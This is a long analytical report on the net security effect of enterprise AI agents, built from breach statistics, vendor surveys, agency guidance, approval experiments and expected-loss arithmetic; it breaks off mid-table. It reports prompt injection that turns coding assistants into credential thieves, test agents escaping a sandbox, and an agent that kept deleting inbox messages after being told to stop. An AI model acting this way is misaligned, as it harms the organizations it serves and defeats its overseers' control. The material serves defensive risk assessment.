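Verizon's summary of its findings has no figure for breaches that a victim's own agents caused or enabled. Investigators can easily record such breaches under older categories. When a thief uses an agent's token, they may record a stolen credential. If the token came from a supplier, as in the Drift theft, the case may count toward the 48% of breaches that involved a third party. An agent that sends customer records to the wrong address might count as human error, which caused 23% of the breaches in IBM's study, or as an IT failure, which caused 22%. Even if agents had played a part in 1% of Verizon's breaches, or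 about 220 cases, the totals would not show it.

### Case files from incident responders

Incident responders see more detail because companies call them in to find out how an attack happened. Sophos, whose analysts investigate thousands of incidents a year, now has a category called agent-initiated compromise. In a typical case, a coding agent installs a software package that an attacker has tampered with or connects to a malicious MCP server, and no one reviews the change before it runs.

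Sophos describes a campaign that used at least 19 packages with names resembling those of real developer tools. Once installed, the packages added a malicious MCP server and used prompt injection to make the victim's own AI assistant collect login keys and cloud credentials and send them out. Sophos considers attacks on AI development tools the most immediate AI-related risk and advises any organization with a development team to make them its top priority.

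That is good evidence that agents have enabled real attacks, but Sophos doesn't say in what share of its cases this happened. Its caution about attackers' AI also applies here. Sophos could prove that one attacker had used about a dozen agents only because the attacker left the whole setup on a device that Sophos analysts could examine. The victim's own agents should be easier to investigate, provided they have separate identities and the company keeps their logs.

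Responders could fill much of this gap by recording, for every case, whether the victim's agent or its credential played a part. If they found 20 such cases among 2,000 incidents, the share would be 1%, and the true figure would probably lie between about 0.6% and 1.5%. To estimate its own risk of such a case, a company would still have to multiply that share by its yearly chance of an incident. Companies currently have no comparable figure for the share.

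### What the dates leave out

All of these data come from before the NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026.

| Source | Period covered |
|---|---|
| IBM's 2025 report | March 2024 to February 2025 |
| IBM's 2026 report | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Verizon's 2026 report | October 2024 to November 2025 |
| Sophos's case files | Up to mid-2026 |

The dates for Verizon's data come from The Brew News (2026); Verizon describes the data as from 2025. Computer Weekly reports that Verizon gathered the data before the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed much of the security industry.

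If more attacks raise everyone's breaches by the same proportion, the break-even ratio stays the same, because it compares organizations with and without the tools in the same period. Changes in breach costs can affect it, though. IBM found that AI-enabled breaches cost about $1 million more than average. If that extra $1 million applied equally to users and non-users of the tools, C would rise from $6 million to $7 million, the saving would stay at $1.93 million, and the break-even increase would fall from 47% to 38%. If attackers also became fast enough to finish before defenders could respond, and that reduced the saving to $1 million, the break-even increase would fall to 17%. Faster attacks could instead make automated defense more valuable, which would raise the break-even increase.

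The next edition may be even harder to interpret. In a follow-up survey in May 2026, 85% of organizations told Ponemon that they planned to spend more on security after learning what the newest AI models could do. When companies add agents, hire staff and replace old systems in the same year, it will be very difficult to tell which of these changes reduced their losses.

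## Reading enterprise surveys on agent incidents

Breach reports rarely record whether a victim's own agent played a part. Companies have reported agent incidents directly in several surveys, but the results differ widely. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) found that 19.5% of organizations had experienced an agent incident. Gravitee (2026), which published a different survey under the same title, puts the share at 88%. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-security company Rubrik supported, reports that 98% had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident".

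Four other surveys fall between the extremes. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two of them. Token Security paid for the first, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), and Zenity for the second, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). The others are AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) and VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*. In the table, entries in quotation marks give the wording of a question, and the others paraphrase the published result.

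| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Date | What a "yes" meant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | Itself | 164 security leaders | August–September 2025 | "experienced a security incident related to AI agents" | 19.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
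| VentureBeat | Itself | 107 people at companies with more than 100 employees | June 2026 | A confirmed incident or a near-miss in the past year | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Gravitee | Itself | 750 IT executives and practitioners | December 2025 | "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident in the past year | 88% |
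| AvePoint | Itself | 750 people responsible for data, security or AI | Published June 2026 | At least one of seven kinds of event in the past year | 88.4% |

Gravitee's question comes from CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), and the Zenity survey's sample and dates come from Claw Times.

### What counts as an incident

VentureBeat's 54% combines the 18% of respondents who had a confirmed incident with the 36% who had a near-miss that somebody caught before it did harm. The 18%, or 19 of the 107 respondents, is therefore the better starting point for estimating how often agents cause losses. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey with a similar split, in which 65% of enterprises had an agent act outside its intended scope, 29% with measurable harm and 36% with a near-miss.

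Gravitee also counted suspected incidents, so a manager who only suspected that an agent had leaked a file could answer yes. Its examples of incidents include agents acting on outdated or incomplete information, which many companies would call a mistake rather than a security incident.

AvePoint gave respondents a list of seven kinds of event. Half reported an agent that improperly exposed or retained sensitive data (50.1%), and almost as many reported one that malicious or untrusted input had manipulated (49.6%). But the list also includes unauthorized "shadow" identities (30.1%) and logs too poor for an investigation (7.1%). These two weaknesses can make an incident more likely or harder to investigate, but they may not have caused any harm. Together they account for at most 37.2 points of the 88.4% who reported any event, so at least 51% of all respondents reported one of the more serious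 events.

AvePoint describes the 88.4% figure as "security breaches" in one place and "incidents" in another. Only some of the seven events are breaches in the usual sense.

The Token Security survey has the opposite problem, because nobody reported an incident without a material effect on the business (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's results, in which two-thirds of the events were near-misses. Token Security's respondents may have counted only harmful events, or the answer options may have made it difficult to report a harmless one. In the same survey, 61% of respondents reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial losses. If the 61% refers only to respondents who had an incident, agents exposed data at about 40% of all the organizations.

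### Companies with more agents report more incidents

All these surveys count companies with at least one incident, so a company with one small incident counts the same as a company with fifty. The result also depends heavily on how many agents each company runs. Gravitee's respondents had 36.9 agents on average. If each agent had an independent 5.6% chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident among 37 agents would be:

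1 − (1 − 0.056)³⁷ ≈ 88%

A company with five of the same agents would have only a 25% chance of an incident. The true rate per agent is unknown, since companies vary widely around the average, but equally risky agents could produce very different survey results depending on how many each company runs.

This probably explains much of NeuralTrust's low figure. In its sample, 46% of organizations had not started using agents and 40% were still running pilots. If every incident happened at an organization with at least a pilot, about 36% of those organizations had an incident. According to NeuralTrust's summary, 72% had "implemented or are scaling" agents, but in its adoption figures only 14% were past the pilot stage.

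Company size may have a similar effect. In VentureBeat's survey, 63% of companies with more than 1,000 employees reported an incident or near-miss, compared with 49% of smaller ones. The date of the survey seems to matter less, because Gravitee found a much higher share in December 2025 than VentureBeat did six months later.

### Who answers the survey

VentureBeat acknowledges that its respondents selected themselves and calls its results "a directional signal". Self-selection can greatly inflate an incident rate, because people who have just dealt with an incident have more reason to answer questions about one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies had an agent incident. If 40% of those companies respond but only 10% of the others do, the survey gets 80 answers from each group and shows a rate of 50%, when the true rate is 20%.

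Results can jump from one survey to the next. In June, 49% of VentureBeat's respondents enforced limited permissions while agents were running, and 30% isolated their riskiest agents. In VentureBeat's later report, *Agentic security*, two-thirds enforced those limits and less than a fifth isolated their riskiest agents. Companies are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, so the difference probably comes from who answered or how VentureBeat worded the questions.

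AvePoint's respondents came in roughly equal numbers from healthcare, finance and government. These sectors hold a lot of sensitive data and face strict rules about reporting its loss, so the survey's results may not apply to a manufacturer.

People at the same company can also give different answers. In Akamai's 2026 API survey, 40% of top executives considered their company's API security testing advanced, but only 28% of the teams doing the work agreed. Executives may never hear about near-misses, and engineers may not know what a confirmed incident cost.

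### Comparisons within one survey

Comparing groups within a survey avoids some of these problems, because everyone answered the same question. VentureBeat found that 47 of 74 companies where agents shared credentials (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of 22 where every agent had its own limited identity (40.9%). VentureBeat says the gap "suggests significance", but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% to 10% of the time. Companies that share credentials may also run more agents. This survey therefore adds little to the case for separate identities.

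AvePoint's own comparison casts doubt on its suggestion that confidence may be a sign of risk. Among respondents who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorized access to data, 72% had an AI-related access incident, compared with 62% of those who were "extremely confident", so the more confident group had the lower rate. To test the idea, AvePoint would need to publish the rate for respondents who were not confident.

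### Unknown agents

The Token Security survey found that 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents, so at least half of all respondents had this confidence and had also discovered unknown agents. In the Zenity survey, 54% reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. AvePoint found that 21.1% of respondents didn't know whether employees were building agents with unapproved tools.

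The survey doesn't fully support the Cloud Security Alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", because it counted companies that had discovered such agents. Those agents are no longer unknown, and a company that never looked would have none to report. The share with unknown agents today could be higher or lower than 82%.

The finding is still useful to a company taking an inventory of its agents, because the company should expect its first list to be incomplete. It also means surveys could understate incident rates as well as overstate them, since nobody can report what an undiscovered agent did.

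### How the wording changes in retelling

Several of these figures become less accurate as other publications repeat them. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) describes "experienced or suspected" incidents as "security breaches and data leaks" at more than 80% of firms. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* also omits "suspected" and gives the sample as 919 people instead of 750. nocode.tech attributes VentureBeat's 18% and 36% to Gravitee, which would make results from 107 people look like results from more than 900.

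Before using a survey figure, a company should find the original wording of the question behind it. If it can't, it should treat the figure as evidence that somebody reported a problem, not as a rate.

### Surveys that report better security

Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders and practitioners for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and it describes one very favorable result in three different ways. On one page of its website, Darktrace writes that 96% find defensive AI "significantly improves their security capabilities", and also that the same 96% agree AI significantly improves the speed and efficiency of their work. In an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, it writes that they agree AI "can" significantly improve speed and efficiency.

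These are three different claims. Someone who has never used a security agent could agree that AI can make the work faster, and someone whose team closes alerts faster could agree that it does, even if the team now misses more attacks. Only the first version is about security, but it is still an opinion about capabilities, not a count of attacks stopped, and it covers AI in general. Only 14% of respondents let AI take corrective action in the SOC without human approval, so the 96% can't mainly describe agents that act alone.

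The other favorable figure is that 67% of early adopters of security agents reported better security. It comes from TechTarget's *How AI agents are transforming enterprise security operations* (2026), a download page for research based on 3,400 executives. On that page, TechTarget doesn't name a sponsor, give the question, or say how many of the executives were early adopters. If one in ten were, the 67% would represent about 228 people.

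Early adopters are also a poor group to ask. They chose the agents and may be reluctant to admit that the choice was bad. Companies that tried agents and gave up may not count as adopters. As with IBM's data, something other than the agents may explain the improvement.

### How both kinds of answer can be true

In Darktrace's survey, 92% of respondents were concerned about the effect of agents on security and 96% agreed that AI helps, so at least 88% must have held both views. These views are compatible because a company can benefit from its security agents and still worry about the agents in its sales department.

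Most companies can also report both an agent incident and better security without contradiction. Suppose ten companies deploy agents. At nine of them, the agents prevent $40,000 of other losses in a year, and managers report that security has improved. At the tenth, the agents prevent nothing. Nine of the ten companies, including the tenth, have an agent incident. The survey answers are the same in both columns below, but in the second, the tenth company's incident is a disaster.

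| | Only small incidents | One large incident |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting an agent incident | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Companies reporting better security | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Losses the agents prevented | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Losses from agent incidents | 9 × $5,000 = $45,000 | 8 × $5,000 + $3,000,000 = $3,040,000 |
| Change in total losses | −$315,000 | +$2,680,000 |

The agents save the group money in the first case and cost it millions in the second. Neither survey question measures the size of a loss, so neither would distinguish the two cases.

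For the same reason, high incident rates don't show that the invented company's guess of a 1% yearly chance of a $3 million loss was too low. If the company had an 18% chance of a confirmed incident, as in VentureBeat's survey, and one incident in 18 caused a loss that large, the guess would be right.

### Who benefits from the figures

Most of the companies behind the alarming surveys sell products meant to address the problems the surveys report. Token Security sells software that finds agents and limits their permissions, and Zenity sells tools to monitor and govern them. Gravitee and AvePoint sell platforms for managing agents. Token Security and Zenity also helped write the questionnaires they paid for, although analysts at the Cloud Security Alliance interpreted the answers. The alliance has published other agent surveys on the same model, including one commissioned by Strata Identity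 in February 2026 and one by Aembit in March.

Darktrace sells defensive AI, so it benefits both when customers fear agents and when they believe AI protects them. VentureBeat, a news publisher, has less direct interest in the answer, but its survey has the smallest sample.

A survey can be accurate even if its sponsor has a commercial interest in the results. NeuralTrust sells protection for agents and still published the lowest incident rate, though it describes the lack of incidents as "the calm before acceleration". A sponsor probably influences the choice of questions more than the results. A company that sells agent monitoring has more reason to ask about incidents than to ask whether a cheaper script would have been safer.

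### Questions for a better survey

A survey that could inform the net effect would put these questions to companies with and without agents:

1. **How many agents did you run over the past 12 months, and roughly how many tasks did they complete?** Without these numbers, nobody can calculate a rate per agent or per task.
2. **How many confirmed incidents, near-misses and suspected incidents involved an agent or its credential?** The survey should define each term and keep the counts separate.
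3. **What did each confirmed incident cost, and what was the largest single loss?** Respondents can estimate such costs. Akamai's survey on APIs arrived at an average of $700,000 a year per organization.
4. **Was an attacker involved, and would a person or an ordinary program with the same access have faced the same risk?** This separates the harm that agents add from the harm they inherit.
5. **Which attacks did your security agents stop that your previous tools or staff would have missed?** Respondents should point to specific cases, because a general impression of better security is easy to form and hard to check.
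6. **What did all security incidents cost you this year and last year, whether or not agents were involved?** Companies without agents provide the baseline.

Survey organizers should choose companies at random from a business register, publish how many declined to answer, and question both an executive and someone in the security operations center at each company. Even then, companies that adopt agents may differ from those that don't, so the survey should record each company's size, industry and security spending.

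Such a survey would also have to be much larger than the current ones. If 1% of companies suffer a serious agent-related loss each year, a random sample of 750 would include only seven or eight, and the estimated share would range from about 0.5% to 2%. The invented company's break-even rate of about 1.7% falls within that range, so we couldn't tell whether its agents help. With 5,000 companies, the range would narrow to between 0.8% and 1.3%.

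## Choosing controls and deciding which tasks to give agents

A company can lower its incident rate without knowing the exact figure, because it decides what each agent may do. Government agencies have published plenty of advice on that decision, but some of it seems to conflict. For example, Australia's cyber authorities have warned organizations to keep agents away from sensitive work but have also recommended AI for defending networks.

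### Low-risk tasks and network defense

The joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published in May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five classes:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker impersonates it.
- **Design and configuration:** the agent's setup is unsafe. For example, a system might check the agent's permissions once at startup and never again.
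- **Behavior:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require restarts.
- **Structural:** connected agents pass on one another's errors. One invents a fact, and the others act on it.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which of several agents caused a wrong payment, because each kept only part of the record.

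The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, the fewest possible permissions, and credentials that expire when the job ends. Risky agents should run in isolation and be unable to alter logs. A person should approve any high-impact or hard-to-reverse action, and the operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and they prioritize containing damage over efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

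The Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the centre, is more enthusiastic in its own paper on cyber defense, also from May. It suggests that during a major incident, AI could triage alerts and carry out several response plans at once while people make the high-impact decisions. On July 24, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders.

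An organization can follow both sets of advice if it starts with limited uses. The directorate would let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Its July statement recommends starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy as confidence grows. In the defense paper's example of a security operations center, the software ranks incidents and analysts review them.

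But even an agent that only ranks incidents has to read sensitive data, such as employees' emails and login records, so the joint guidance, taken literally, would rule out nearly every useful security agent. In one of the directorate's own examples, a red team, which attacks its own organization to find weaknesses, gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to read about the organization's systems, accounts and known flaws. The model works out how an attacker could combine several minor weaknesses to break in. That helps the defenders, but anyone who stole the results would have a plan of attack.

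A more practical way to judge whether a task is low-risk is to consider what could happen if the agent failed. An agent that reads sensitive logs but can't send or change anything may be safer than one that handles public information and can publish to the company's website.

The advice to add autonomy as confidence grows is hard to follow because, according to the six agencies, current evaluation methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A company therefore can't wait for a test to certify its agent. Instead, it can grant one new action at a time, check its own records before granting the next, and refuse any action whose worst outcome it couldn't survive.

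### What NIST and OWASP add

NIST is still developing more detailed advice on agents. In October 2026 it renamed one of its projects after a US executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and countering attackers who use AI. These areas correspond to the exposures, gains and changing baseline that make up the net effect, so the profile could help a company check its estimate for omissions. NIST is still reviewing public comments on the draft.

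The renamed project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, will adapt NIST's general catalog of security controls to AI, but the versions for single agents and groups of agents are still only proposals. NIST's January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), put the volume on agents last of five and planned to finish the series in 2027. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* is still asking for comments on what a third project, on agents' identities, should cover. Companies can replace shared passwords and permanent keys without waiting for any of these projects. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that existing standards such as OAuth already support limited, short-lived access.

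OWASP's lists are more developed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks and gives a real example for most of them. Many overlap with the joint guidance, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and failures that spread between agents. One useful addition is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which a confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action. None of the joint guidance's five classes covers this mistake, although the guidance relies on human approval for the most dangerous actions.

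In September 2026, OWASP (2026) updated its separate list for all applications built on language models, using data from thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency, meaning that a system can do more than it should, now ranks third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. The ranking can help a company decide what to check first, but it doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to cause a loss. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organizations enforce limits while an agent runs.

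Compliance with a framework does not show whether an agent reduces expected losses overall. Suppose a triage agent meets every requirement and adds only $5,000 a year in expected losses, but catches nothing that analysts would have missed and saves them no useful time. Overall, it raises expected losses by $5,000 a year. Another agent fails an audit because of a shared key and poor logs. It adds $30,000 a year in expected losses but prevents $60,000 in other losses, so it lowers expected losses by $30,000 overall. The company should still fix the second agent's faults, but ranking the two agents by their audit results would put them in the wrong order.

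The Australian Signals Directorate also advises buyers to ask which security outcomes a product improves, with figures from real operations, and what happens when the AI fails. The answers can help buyers estimate the product's net effect on security.

### Five questions about one agent

A company can turn this advice into five questions to answer before it gives an agent a task:

1. **What does the agent read?** The answer should cover both data a thief would want and text that outsiders can write.
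2. **What can it change?** The company should check the agent's actual permissions, not the product description.
3. **Can someone undo each change?** If so, how long would it take, and what harm would remain?
4. **Who approves each action?** Some actions need no approval, some need a person's, and the agent should never be able to take others.
5. **How does someone stop it?** A named person should be able to cut off its access at any hour and should have practiced doing so.

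An organization needs a way to stop an agent that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as revoking the agent's credential. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

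Here are possible answers for two security agents:

| Question | Read-only triage agent | Agent that can suspend user accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | Alerts, login records and reported emails, including text from attackers | The same |
| What can it change? | Nothing; it recommends a verdict | It suspends accounts and logs their users out |
| Can someone undo it? | An analyst can reject the verdict | An administrator can restore the account in minutes, but not a missed deadline |
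| Who approves it? | An analyst decides on every alert | Nobody for ordinary accounts; the person on call for administrators' accounts |
| How does someone stop it? | Revoke its access and return to the old queue | Revoke its right to suspend accounts, then restore them from a separate administrator account |

The read-only agent is a reasonable first deployment if it can't send data out. The main remaining danger is that analysts rely too much on it when it labels an alert harmless. Microsoft's phishing agent closes alerts itself, so it is not read-only. Reopening an alert takes seconds, but somebody first has to notice that the agent was wrong.

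The decision is harder for the agent that suspends accounts. It can stop an intruder within seconds, but an attacker might trick it into locking out the security team. The agent therefore needs to be permanently blocked from changing some accounts, including the one administrators would use to restore the others. It should be able to suspend the remaining accounts but not delete them.

With its current agents, the invented company expects to lose $60,000 a year to email account takeovers. Suppose letting an agent suspend accounts immediately would prevent a third of that loss, or $20,000. The agent would also wrongly suspend 50 accounts a year, at a cost of $200 each, and each year there would be a 1% chance that a hijacked or faulty agent suspends all 300 accounts, at a cost of $1 million. Limiting the agent to five suspensions an hour would cut the cost of that event to about $20,000. The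 company could also have a person approve each suspension, but the delay would reduce the prevented loss to $5,000.

| Design | Takeover loss prevented | Wrong suspensions | Mass suspension | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, no limit | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Acts alone, five accounts an hour | $20,000 | $10,000 | $200 | −$9,800 |
| A person approves each suspension | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | −$5,000 |

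On these guesses, a simple limit works better than human approval. With the limit, though, the agent couldn't keep up with an attacker who took over 50 accounts at once, and a person would have to step in. The last row assumes that the person rejects every wrong suspension. If half of them got through, they would cost $5,000 and cancel the benefit.

### Why people approve harmful actions

Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. NIST notes that attackers already exploit it in login systems by sending repeated approval requests until the victim accepts.

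Much of the evidence on agents comes from coding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That rate doesn't prove users are careless, since it would be the right one if 3% of requests were unsafe.

Anthropic ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected six of the 116 it allowed.

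Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But that was true throughout, so it doesn't explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests.

People did much better in Yan's study, which had 113 participants without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that participants who judged each action individually blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. They had good reason to stay alert, because they made only 18 decisions and more than a third of the actions were excessive. At most companies, harmful requests are probably much rarer.

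Another group in the study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, because participants liked the extra actions even though they hadn't asked for them.

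Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests telling users whether they could reverse the action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

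Companies can make human approval more useful by asking for it less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the remainder to a person. Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions a day. If the rules block two and allow 190, a person reviews the other eight. At two minutes each, that takes 16 minutes, while reviewing all 200 would take more than six hours.

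People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

### What each control lowers, and what it costs

Each control makes a harmful event either less likely or less damaging. The table uses the two approval experiments and the incidents from earlier sections.

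| Control | What it lowers | Cost in speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Cost of a theft or mistake | Work stops when the agent lacks access it needs | Drift's email tokens exposed only a few accounts |
| Credentials that expire | Probability that a leaked key still works | Little if renewal is automatic | More than 64% of the old leaked secrets GitGuardian retested still worked |
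| Human approval | Probability of a harmful action | Minutes or hours per request | People blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and about 60% of excessive actions in Yan's |
| Automated check of actions | Probability of a harmful action | A short delay, and some safe actions blocked | 89% blocked in Anthropic's experiment, about 54% in Yan's |
| Isolation | Cost of a hijacking or mistake | Extra setup for each new tool | OpenAI's test agents escaped from a sandbox, so isolation can fail |
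| Monitoring, with someone on call | Cost, by ending the event sooner | None for the agent, but it takes staff time | Hugging Face detected an intrusion but responded late |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Cost of deleted data | None for the agent | PocketOS recovered some data from a separate backup |

People may stop using a control that slows them down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off. An estimate of a control's benefit should therefore use the share of work for which the control is on, not the share the company's policy requires. If requiring approval for all of an agent's work would prevent half of its harmful actions, but staff turn approval off for a quarter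 of that work, it prevents about 38% of them.

Most of this evidence is about single actions or incidents. No published study seems to compare companies' yearly losses with and without any one of these controls, but two other comparisons come closer.

Anthropic examined real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The check may not account for the whole difference, because users who chose different settings may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

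IBM's breach study covers a wider range of organizations, and its figures suggest that AI-related breaches were much rarer among those with access controls on AI. Better management may explain part of that gap, and the survey didn't test which controls mattered.

Because the evidence is so thin, it makes sense to start with controls that limit the damage from an incident, which a company can check itself. An administrator can confirm in an afternoon that a token gives access to 50 customer cases instead of 500,000, or that a backup restores properly. But nobody can verify in advance that an automated check will stop next year's attacks. Controls that limit damage also reduce the worst-case loss.

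## Combining gains and losses in one estimate

A company can combine its rough figures for what each agent prevents, what it exposes and what the controls change in one calculation. For example, a large hypothetical company runs three agents and faces only one kind of breach, which keeps the arithmetic short. Agent A triages alerts and has read-only access. Agent B reads email from outside and can send messages. Agent C writes code and holds credentials for the production systems.

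### The inputs and where they come from

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a breach without agents | 4% | Assumed, within a measured range |
| Cost of a breach | $5 million | Measured, as an average for other companies |
| A: share of breaches prevented | 25% | Assumed |
| A: added chance of a breach | 0.1 percentage points | Assumed |
| B: added chance of a breach | 1 point | Assumed |
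| C: share of breaches prevented | 10% | Assumed |
| C: added chance of a breach | 0.5 points | Assumed |
| C: yearly chance of a serious accident | 10% | Assumed |
| C: cost of that accident | $200,000 | Assumed |

The $5 million is close to the $4.99 million average that IBM found, but most incidents cost far less. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 US insurance claims with recorded losses. Half of them cost more than $83,000, and only 2.5% cost more than $5 million. Claims from large companies are much more likely to reach that size. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion were for $5 million or more, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies.

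Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), the best public source for the yearly probability, estimates that a typical firm has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident within a year, with sector estimates ranging from 4.1% in entertainment to 11.2% in manufacturing. These figures are upper bounds because the calculation includes only organizations already in a database of past incidents. If 24% of a large company's incidents cost at least $5 million, a 9.3% chance of any incident becomes a 2.2% chance of one that large. Large companies also have more incidents than typical firms, so 4% is plausible for this company, though it would be much too high for a small one.

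The figures for the agents are weaker. B's 1 point is the middle case from the earlier estimate of an email assistant's yearly injection risk. C's 10% is optimistic, because about 31% of the breaches in Verizon's annual study began with an exploited software flaw, and C would have to prevent a third of those. No loss records can yet replace these guesses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure agents, uses records of cyber claims, outages and AI incidents to estimate what an agent's failure might cost, but it treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims.

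### From single agents to a total

Without agents, the expected annual loss is 4% of $5 million, or $200,000. Each agent on its own would change it as follows:

| Agent | Chance of a breach | Expected loss, with accidents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% × 0.75 + 0.1% = 3.1% | $155,000 | −$45,000 |
| B | 4% + 1% = 5% | $250,000 | +$50,000 |
| C | 4% × 0.9 + 0.5% = 4.1% | $205,000 + $20,000 = $225,000 | +$25,000 |

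The three changes add up to +$30,000, but that sum counts some prevented breaches twice. If A stops a quarter of breaches, C can only stop a tenth of the remaining three quarters. Together they leave 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of the original breaches, so they prevent 32.5% instead of 35%. With all three agents:

expected loss = (4% × 0.675 + 0.1% + 1% + 0.5%) × $5,000,000 + 10% × $200,000 = $235,000

The net effect is +$35,000 a year, so the agents make the company less secure.

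Multiplying the two shares is correct only if C is as likely to prevent a breach that A would have prevented as one that A would have missed. If C prevents only breaches that A would also have prevented, the combined saving is 25% and the net effect is +$50,000. If A and C never prevent the same breach, the saving is 35% and the net effect is +$30,000.

A might also catch some of the breaches that begin with B or C. If it stopped a quarter of them, the net effect would fall to about +$16,000. The estimate leaves this out because a hijacked agent uses legitimate access and may not trigger an alert.

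### How the controls flip the sign

Now the company restricts the two riskier agents. B can still write to colleagues, but a person has to release any message to an outsider. C gets short-lived credentials for a test environment, a person approves each change to production, and C can't reach the backups. Suppose these controls cut B's exposure from 1 point to 0.2, C's exposure from 0.5 points to 0.1, and the chance of an accident from 10% to 1%:

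expected loss = (4% × 0.675 + 0.1% + 0.2% + 0.1%) × $5,000,000 + 1% × $200,000 = $157,000

The net effect is now −$43,000. The agents prevent the same $65,000 of losses as before, but the losses they add fall from $100,000 to $22,000. The limits on B account for $40,000 of that reduction, C's narrower credentials for $20,000 and the lower chance of an accident for $18,000. Either the limits on B alone or the two improvements to C together would have been enough to make the net effect negative.

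These controls are worth up to $78,000 a year to the company, which it can weigh against their cost in staff time and slower work. Even with the controls, B prevents no breaches and adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss. Without B, the net effect would be −$53,000. The company should keep B only if its work is worth more than the added expected loss and the cost of supervising it combined.

### Which inputs matter most

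A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the result. The table starts from the version with controls.

| Input | Range | Net effect across the range |
|---|---|---|
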